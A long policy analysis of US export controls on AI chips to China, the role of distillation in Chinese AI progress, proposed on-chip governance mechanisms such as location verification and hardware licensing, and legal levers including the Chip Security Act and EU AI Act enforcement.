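The Institute for Progress found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese laboratories rent. Yet the best Chinese models trail by only about six and a half months. Epoch AI finds a similar average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute estimated from past trends that a 16-fold advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The Institute attributes the shortfall of six and a half months to distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones.

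These figures allow a rough estimate of what further restrictions might achieve. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time to the lead, each adds 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. The estimated lead before distillation is then 3.25 × log₂ *r* months for an advantage of *r*.

| American advantage | What could produce it | Lead before distillation | Lead after subtracting 6.5 months |
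|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | China's laboratories double their compute | 9.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 16-fold | The present position | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 24-fold | They lose a third of it | 14.9 months | 8.4 months |
| 32-fold | They lose half of it | 16.3 months | 9.8 months |

Taking away every rented chip would thus add about two months to the American lead, while ending distillation would add six and a half months. The calculation is crude, but it explains why a developer can lose a lot of hardware without falling much further behind.

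The rental rule seems more effective in ChinaTalk's November model because that model instead measures how much later China's large clusters reach a given amount of computing power. Every ten percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. Stopping half would delay China's hardware by five or six months. Its AI models would probably be delayed less, since their developers could keep learning from American models.

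The controls didn't create the whole 16-fold advantage either, because American companies also spend far more. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that Chinese investment, public and private, still trails American private investment and that China wastes some of its chips by allocating them poorly among companies. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. That sevenfold gap between the countries is much smaller than the gap between their leading laboratories. The Chinese government might narrow the gap between laboratories by giving its best ones more of the chips that China already has.

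### The dispute over distillation

The Institute's estimate for distillation is based on little evidence, some of it from DeepSeek's own experiments. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The result shows that distillation can be very effective, but both models were DeepSeek's, so it doesn't measure how much a leading Chinese model gains from Claude or ChatGPT.

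The scale of the copying is easier to establish. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS (2026) cites an April memorandum in which the White House also found deliberate copying on an industrial scale. The Chinese government rejects the accusation.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a 2026 essay, disputes the conclusion that Chinese progress would stop or slow greatly without American models. It accepts that American models' outputs give a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. ChinaTalk leans the other way and thinks Chinese laboratories gain more than six and a half months from following closely, because they can also hear about successful methods and buy older training data cheaply.

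The American laboratories have since begun hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for customers who seem to be harvesting it. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that this has reduced the data collected by 90 to 99% and cost the company perhaps 5 to 7% of its revenue. If the Institute is right and the defenses last, the gap should widen in the coming months.

There are signs that the gap has widened. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes estimates rising from between three and six months to as much as nine. But the US government restricted rented chips at about the same time, so nobody can yet say which measure had more effect. The defenses against copying also have limits. Resellers offer Chinese customers access to Claude through other countries, and a developer can still see the code that a model writes and the tools it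 uses. Chinese laboratories seem to have copied most in coding.

An outsider can therefore also withhold access to models. This differs from withholding chips because a developer has to keep copying new American models, since each is soon out of date. The American side can therefore influence the pace of Chinese development. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held back new models for six more months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

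### Slower, but not steered

The controls have almost certainly delayed Chinese developers. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. RAND describes companies having to choose between building better models now and protecting themselves against future sanctions. But the controls have not stopped any identifiable kind of work. Chinese laboratories still train large models, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

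The evidence that the controls direct developers' conduct is much weaker, because they were barely designed to do so. BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules were meant to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips critical for military advantage. It named nothing a Chinese laboratory could do to have the restrictions lifted. A developer that tested its models thoroughly for dangerous abilities would be refused chips just like one that did no testing, so the refusal gives it no reason to test.

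Conditions on sales come closer to directing behavior. A Chinese buyer of H200s has to screen its users, and a Johor data center that wants more chips has to know who owns its customers. Oracle canceled a reported plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. In each case the outsider offered continued supply in return for compliance. None of these conditions concerns model safety, but a supplier could write one that does.

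ByteDance may have changed its conduct under American pressure. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI division to stop distilling outside models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives two accounts of why. The Information reported that Zhang wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as arguing that a company that copies Claude can close the gap but will struggle to get ahead. Both accounts may be true, but if the second reason was decisive, ByteDance would have made the same decision without American pressure.

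### China's responses

China's government has responded partly by refusing the chips itself. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of them. It generally discourages purchases of American AI chips so that Huawei and others have customers, though it made exceptions in 2026 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and officials reportedly often ignore gray-market imports. This weakens any American offer to resume sales in return for a concession from China's government, which doesn't entirely want the chips even though Chinese companies do.

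China also has goods to withhold. In October 2025, days after the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by firms already on it, China announced broad new controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and chipmaking equipment. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures for a year. The Federal Register (2025) records the American suspension, which runs from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026. This is the clearest change of conduct by both governments in the episode. China's controls worked as a threat because there was an obvious way to end them.

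A newer Chinese proposal looks less powerful. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology already public through open releases, and it doesn't cover foreign users who reach a Chinese model through a website or app. American developers would lose little because they are ahead in most of this technology. Countries that want Chinese companies to install advanced systems for them would have more to lose.

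### Do the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls excluded Huawei's best competitor from China and so gave Huawei a large home market it could not have won alone. Some evidence supports this. The researcher Kyle Chan told a US House committee that China was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. Huawei has brought forward its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027, and said in February 2026 that its AI chips outsold Nvidia's in China. These critics think the United States should sell China chips that are good enough to keep its developers dependent on them.

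The reply is that China may be unable to replace Nvidia even if it wants to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can't get the equipment to move beyond its 7-nanometer process, which is several generations behind TSMC's best. The analysis generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, yet finds that their combined computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's output to 2% over that period. Epoch AI also expects less than 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and considers memory the main obstacle, because Huawei has too little high-bandwidth memory to finish all the processors it can make.

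For an outsider that fears a particular AI capability, Huawei's total production matters more than how it compares with Nvidia's. In this forecast, Huawei's production rises fivefold in two years, and it falls as a percentage of Nvidia's only because Nvidia's grows much faster. If China eventually makes enough memory, its factories could supply several very large training runs, even though they produce far less than TSMC's.

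The US government has even tried to deter companies from using Chinese substitutes for American chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules, since American technology may have gone into making them. Such a warning can discourage buyers in other countries, but it is unlikely to influence a Chinese company whose government wants it to use the chips.

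Events in 2025 also weaken the argument for selling. The United States reopened H20 sales, and China responded by restricting them, which suggests that its government would pursue self-sufficiency whether or not American chips were available. But the controls may have led private companies to put more effort into it. DeepSeek would have had much less reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips if it could have bought as many Nvidia chips as it wanted. Once that work is complete, a later American offer of chips will be worth less to the company.

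So far, production limits have mattered more than motivation. Those limits depend on the controls on machines and memory, for which the United States needs the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The November rule shows that restrictions at such a chokepoint can take effect quickly but imprecisely. According to ChinaTalk, the rule ended a route that let chip factories approve Chinese designers' orders themselves, and TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, as well as to phone makers such as Xiaomi, which were not the main concern. Holland & Knight adds that chip designers in Israel, a close American partner, face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

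### An outsider that wants several things

The American government has never settled what it wants from these controls. It wants to limit Chinese military power, but it also wants Nvidia to earn money and, since January 2026, has wanted a share of the sales for itself. BIS described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, though BIS has to enforce it. A week later, according to ChinaTalk, President Trump pressed Nvidia's board into bringing back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during a scandal over diverted chips. C4ADS lists the lack of a permanent legal framework among the system's weaknesses.

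Frequent changes to export rules weaken the outsider's leverage both when it withholds chips and when it allows their sale. Chinese companies can hope that the next decision will go their way, so they have reason to wait, apply for licenses and keep their smuggling contacts. They also can't count on being allowed to buy American chips for long, so they have reason to invest in Huawei even while those chips are on sale.

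American officials and advocates haven't agreed on how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington who favored stricter controls, so that the United States would have room to slow its own AI development, how large the lead should be. None had a clear figure, and Qian concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". Amodei has also argued for keeping the lead over autocracies as large as possible, to give democracies room to slow down. A government with that aim can't tell China when the pressure would end, and it can't easily tell its own developers when the lead is large enough for them to slow down.

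## Limits built into the chips

US export controls apply mainly before a chip reaches the buyer. The US government can refuse further shipments to a foreign data center but has little control over the chips already running there. Engineers have proposed several ways to extend that control. A chip could report its approximate location, count the operations it performs, or stop working when its license expires. Such features could handle some of the checks an on-site inspector would make. Location checks are close to ready, but mechanisms that would let outsiders see what a developer is training exist mainly as designs.

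### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite positioning is the obvious way to locate a chip, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises against relying on it. The signals don't reliably penetrate data centers, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS prefers to measure delay, because no signal travels faster than light. The check has four steps:

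1. A trusted server at a known location, or landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and notes how long the exchange took.
4. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.

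Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond through air or empty space, and about 200 km through optical fiber. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 5 × 300 = 1,500 km away, or 1,000 km if the signal traveled only through fiber. Only the larger limit is safe against cheating, because part of the route could be a radio link.

A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little, because internet traffic takes detours. In one of IAPS's examples, data from Moscow to New York passes through Stockholm and Munich and travels 11,050 km instead of 7,500. IAPS suspects that a test based on the speed of light would often fail to clear properly located chips, perhaps more than half the time. More landmarks would help, especially near borders. The table shows how quickly a chip would have to reply to a landmark in one city to prove that it isn't in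 another.

| Landmark | City to rule out | Distance | Reply needed in less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk | Kaliningrad | 100 km | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 2 milliseconds |
| Seoul | Qingdao | 600 km | 4 milliseconds |

An uncompromised chip that replies through fiber could be at most 400 km of cable from the Seoul landmark, and any delay from network equipment would lower that limit.

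Regulators could accept slower replies, but *5G CATS* (2026) calculates that every millisecond of tolerance lets an owner hide about 100 km of extra fiber. The paper proposes running the check over a low-delay service on the mobile phone network. In simulation, this reduced variation in delay to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system caught every attempt to disguise a 300 km relay.

Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested this method on a rented cloud machine. The method accepted the true location but did not rule out two of the 11 false ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists both converting delay into distance and combining the distances as technical problems.

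The location check needn't reveal much about the owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a variant in which the chip measures the delay itself and reports only that it is in a permitted area.

### What a location check misses

A successful check proves that a device with the chip's key is inside the circle. It doesn't show what the chip is computing or who is using it, so a chip in Malaysia can pass every check while a Chinese company rents it.

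The check also can't detect a chip that is in a crate or switched off. This gap is serious because smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests another check that would cover these chips. The US government would pick a few serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner had secretly sold a tenth of its chips, a request for 30 would include at least one missing chip 96% of the time. Embassy staff would have to recognize replicas, but the owner couldn't deceive them by staging a data center. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant even posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

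Location checks are cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a cost of $25,000 per server, so the higher figure would pay for 500. Researchers have already built a rudimentary location check for the H100.

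### Meters and licenses

A meter would show an outsider how much a chip had computed. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, but their designers meant them for debugging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as the cheapest basis for a meter and the easiest to defeat. James Petrie, a researcher in compute security, has instead proposed building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of these circuits would use half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

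Suppose a regulator gives each H100 an allowance of 10²¹ operations. At 40% of peak speed, the allowance would last 29 days. But 100,000 such chips could together complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Limiting the size of a run therefore also requires establishing which chips worked on it.

Licensing would let an authority limit a chip's use as well as measure it. The chip periodically needs a new license signed with the authority's key, and it slows down or stops without one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a RAND scheme in which a chip with an expired license falls to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would then do the work of 1,000, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take eight years instead of 29 days. The authority could also refuse licenses to chips that can't prove their location, which IAPS compares to printer cartridges that work only in one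 region.

Licenses could make it easier to compel a developer to act, because an outsider would only have to withhold the next license and could end the pressure by issuing it. Withholding a license can also affect chips the developer already has, which an embargo can't.

Another built-in limit would slow the connections between chips. One proposal would let chips communicate quickly only within an approved group, and hold communication with chips outside the group to less than one gigabyte a second. This would make ordinary training across groups impractical. But sending a terabyte of weights at one gigabyte a second takes about 17 minutes, which hardly matters if the groups exchange results only a few times a day, as low-communication training allows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also found no analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training without hurting legitimate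 scientific computing.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would give each AI chip a second processor, called a "guarantee processor", to supervise it. Both would sit inside a sealed enclosure, and all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable itself.

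The guarantee processor could certify how much compute a training run used, what data went into it and which training methods the developer applied. It could also help prove that a developer did not do something. For example, if the declared jobs account for every operation the chips performed, no capacity was left for a secret run. But the accounting has to be very accurate. In a fleet of a million H100s, 1% of unexplained computation equals the work of 10,000 chips, enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 290 days.

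This is much closer to what a resident inspector could learn, and the developer wouldn't have to show anyone its weights. It could even let an outsider check that a developer had used a particular safety technique, if someone could write the requirement as a rule a processor can test, though people would still have to judge whether the technique worked.

FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the supervision would slow the AI chip.

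Rival states would also have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that they design it together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to insert a hidden weakness. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie give an increase in overhead from 5% to 10% as an example of an acceptable tradeoff.

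Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If the tests always recognize a compromised device, inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of finding a single bad device, a 63% chance of finding at least one of 1,000, and would almost certainly find at least one of 10,000. Sampling protects much better against a secret training run, which needs many chips, than against the theft of a model, which Aarne and Petrie think might need only one.

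### How ready the mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms and places some at more than one level because different versions are at different stages. It also counts inspections and export controls as hardware-level mechanisms.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Physical inspections, cloud providers' records, export controls |
| Near-term | Location checks in software, chip registries |
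| Requires research and development | On-chip meters, cryptographic proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, hardware-enforced licenses |
| Speculative | Joint approval of training runs by several parties, built-in limits on connections between chips |

Governments can already count chips and read the records of cooperative cloud companies, but they can't yet verify what a distrustful rival did with its own chips. A treaty would mainly have to establish this, and the mechanisms for doing so are among the least mature.

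On-chip meters would take leading chip companies between 18 months and four years to develop, according to an estimate the paper cites, and about four more years to become widespread. If work began now, the meters would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and late 2034. The paper warns that chipmaking may be less concentrated by then, in which case the few governments that could require these features today would no longer control enough of the supply.

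### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The original House bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every chip it covered. A looser version, which a House committee passed in March 2026, allows a year and accepts several alternatives, including periodic audits at the buyer's site (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Rehman, who has no legal background, worries that owners could prepare for audits held at regular intervals. Commerce would choose among the alternatives, so the law might not lead to any new technology in the chips.

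A June 2026 draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. That could be valuable, because a smuggled chip is more likely to stop responding than to report a false location.

The bill has not yet become law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that on December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century. As of November, the White House had not endorsed the measure, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

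The chip industry's main technical objection has become hard to defend. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could do the tracking.

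The act would apply only to exported chips. The five largest AI sites are all in the United States, so the act would not help a foreign government learn what happens there.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has started requiring tracking without waiting for Congress. On November 30, 2026, it announced that some foreign cloud companies specializing in AI would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies which chips they have and where those chips are. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery and that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about half a percent of the 20 million advanced AI chips that Epoch AI had counted worldwide.

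Data center operators install the software themselves. Nvidia says it collects data on the machines' condition and can't change their settings. Once a day, or on request, it also checks that each chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. This check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it doesn't cover the H100 and H200.

Fleet Intelligence can't stop a chip from working, and a smuggler won't install it. It can still help investigators who know which chips a company bought, because they can ask about any that stop reporting. Customers feel pressure to cooperate because they need more chips. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026) that the company would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).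 But Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### Old chips and chips from elsewhere

Limits built into new chips don't affect the chips that companies have already installed. Location checks partly avoid this problem because a firmware update can add them to some existing chips. Supporters of meters and licenses have to rely on total computing power growing until the older chips are a small share of it. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling each year for four years after the last unprotected chip left the factory, unprotected chips would supply a little over 1% (1/81) of the total.

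That small share could still be dangerous, since even one percent of today's stock could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in six days. Aarne and Petrie would register the old chips and have intelligence agencies look for secret stockpiles. They accept that some small clusters would go undetected, but doubt that this would matter for the most powerful models. That is reassuring if the concern is a rival getting ahead, but much less so if it is a particular dangerous capability, because better algorithms bring that capability within reach of small clusters.

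Chips from Chinese factories would lack any feature that only the United States requires. This is a limited problem today because Huawei makes relatively few chips, but it would grow with Huawei's output. A treaty could require the same hardware from every manufacturer, and Aarne and Petrie propose enforcing it by stationing representatives of each major bloc in the factories. They would have to stay permanently, but in fewer than two dozen advanced chip plants rather than hundreds of data centers.

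### Tampering and tamper evidence

A chip's owner has unlimited time to tamper with it in private. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key that identifies a chip, which would let another device answer location checks in its place. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences instead, and their prototype recognized up to 100% of chips in small tests.

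Security features can also introduce weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes this argument against the bill. The argument is strongest against an off-switch, because an attacker who gained control of one could shut down a data center. An attacker could do much less with a read-only location check.

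*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that protection doesn't have to be perfect. To deter companies and criminal groups, it only has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state with specialized laboratories could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be implausibly expensive. A state poses a greater danger if it plants a flaw during design or manufacturing, because the flaw would affect every chip in a production run.

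Against states, the paper therefore recommends tamper evidence, which is meant to ensure that any interference leaves traces an inspector can find later, like the seals used in nuclear inspections. If someone had tampered with 5% of the chips at a site and every case left visible traces, an inspector who examined 60 random chips would find at least one about 95% of the time. Occasional visits, or perhaps chips that the owner sends to an embassy, can then replace a permanent guard, but tamper evidence is useless if the host state refuses both.

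### Who holds the off-switch

Many buyers don't want a foreign government to be able to turn off their computers. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the company replied that they contained no kill switches or backdoors. Critics of the Chip Security Act fear that location tracking alone could drive customers to Huawei. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* answers that the bill's text can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. But the version of the bill that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy criticized also ordered a study of further mechanisms, including ones that could slow or disable chips, so a buyer could reasonably wonder whether more demands would follow location checks.

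That suspicion could cancel the benefit of an off-switch even for the government that controls it. In the starting case of the earlier example, with an 80% chance of detection and a loss of 100, the threat outweighed gains of up to 30. Suppose an off-switch raises the chance of punishment after detection from 50% to 90%, but also leads the target to think it has a 50% chance, rather than 10%, of being cut off even if it complies. The threat would then outweigh gains only up to (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.5) × 100 = 22.

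The switch could also stop an honest chip by accident. If a system sets its time limit so that 99.9% of honest replies pass and checks each chip every hour, an honest chip will fail about nine times a year. *5G CATS* proposes short "execution leases" for this reason. A chip that fails a check pauses until it passes the next one, whereas a design that erased the chip's key would disable it after a single slow reply.

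Deliberate abuse is harder to prevent. Whoever signs the licenses could favor domestic companies, punish a country in an unrelated dispute or suppress research it dislikes. Petrie and colleagues would divide the power among governments, so that a license needed approval from all or a majority of them. But if every government has to approve renewals, any one of them can shut down all the chips by refusing to sign, and if a majority is enough, it can shut down a minority's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline set of rules for chips to fall back on when governments disagree. This would limit the damage from a veto, but also what the outsiders could achieve by withholding their approval.

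## Jurisdiction and access to markets

New chip features take years to spread, but a government can give orders to a company now. An outsider can reach a foreign developer by law in two ways. It can use its authority over the company that operates the data center, or it can set conditions on sales to its own citizens and businesses.

### Authority over the operator

A state normally has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory. International law also lets it claim jurisdiction over its nationals abroad, including companies. An American company that runs a data center in Sweden therefore answers to Sweden because of where the building is, and to the United States because of where the company is based. A company that runs data centers is useful to a government because it can keep records of large computing jobs, check AI developers' claims about their chip use, and refuse to serve developers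 that break the rules.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computing power governments could reach this way. They searched 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked the results by hand and found 775 data center projects in 123 countries. They left out the United States, where American jurisdiction is clear. The projects, existing or planned by the third quarter of 2024, were worth $360 billion. Most had not published their chip numbers, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing power. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it, but not if it only provided money or hardware.

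| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | about 0% |
| Other, from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other, from abroad | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies thus run relatively few of the projects, but these include many of the most expensive. Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States:

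0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

The US government could therefore claim jurisdiction over roughly three-quarters of the world's capacity. The figure could be too low, because American companies run about 75% of the investment whose operator is known, and if they ran the same share of the rest, the total would be almost 90%. The figure could also be too high, since Chinese projects often go unreported. Some planned sites may never open, and 12% of the projects had already reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks.

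A government may have a legal claim over a data centre abroad but be unable to enforce it. If the US government ordered an American operator to disconnect a customer at its data centre in another country, and that country's government ordered it to keep the customer connected, the operator would have to break one country's law. The host government could enforce its order more easily because its police are nearby. The operator might be able to cut the customer off remotely, but the host could then seize the site or give it to a local company. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins warn in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that laws aimed at infrastructure abroad are difficult to enforce and that other states may contest them. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States to have to negotiate its claims with host governments. It has already done so under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American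 authorities demand data that American companies store abroad.

Authority over operators could outlast American dominance in chips, because it still applies if a data center buys its next chips from another country. But it mainly helps the United States. Measured by investment, American companies were the only identified operators in 26 countries, and Chinese companies in eight. A government worried about American developers gains almost nothing from this authority, since the largest American sites are in the United States and belong to American companies. That government's best legal route is through the developers' customers.

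### What the EU requires of foreign developers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and classifies it as posing "systemic risk". The developer can contest this classification, and the Commission can extend it to models below the threshold that are similarly capable.

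Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any serious risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. A foreign developer must appoint a representative in the EU. It must also keep records of training, including the computing resources and energy used, and hand them over on request.

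Through these duties, the Commission can learn things that no satellite could show. A developer must notify it within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that a model will reach it. But a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs 10²⁵ operations in about three days, so a developer that decided on such a run and started at once could finish before the notice was due. A developer planning a much larger run would know earlier that it was going to cross the threshold.

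### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, through its AI Office, which alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to its help page for the Act, the Commission can request information and request access to a model for testing. It can also require a developer to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office prefers to begin with informal technical talks and to use these powers if talks aren't enough.

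The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with worldwide turnover of €30 billion would risk a fine of up to €900 million, which is substantial but far less than the estimated $39 billion cost of Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Losing the European market would hurt such a company much more than the fine.

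The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One covered security, independent testing and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

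In September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over specific incidents.

Staffing may limit what the Commission can do. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A Pour Demain report, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office does have outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a channel for whistleblowers, both described in The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark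 AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The channel could partly make up for having nobody on site.

### A model that stays inside the company

Conditions on sales have much less effect if a developer doesn't sell its best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 24 that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the companies should stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models.

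Developers already use some models only internally. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Even models meant for the public may be kept internal for months; OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

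Lawyers can't yet say whether the AI Act covers models that developers use only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) presents several arguments that it does. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU, as well as systems abroad whose output someone uses there. A system is a model plus the software and tools around it. The rules for general-purpose models begin when a developer places a model on the market. But under the Act's preamble, a model counts as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. An internal model needs this software and these tools to do most useful work, so Pistillo thinks many internal models would meet this condition.

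Some exemptions count against applying the Act to AI that a company uses only internally. The same passage of the preamble exempts purely internal uses that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, and research on a model before anyone puts it into service. Pistillo reads the science exemption narrowly and compares it with EU chemicals law, which treats small laboratory experiments differently from product development. On that reading, the exemption could cover a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it, but not one that helps develop the next product. Pistillo accepts that research and product development are hard to separate, because pure research may later improve products.

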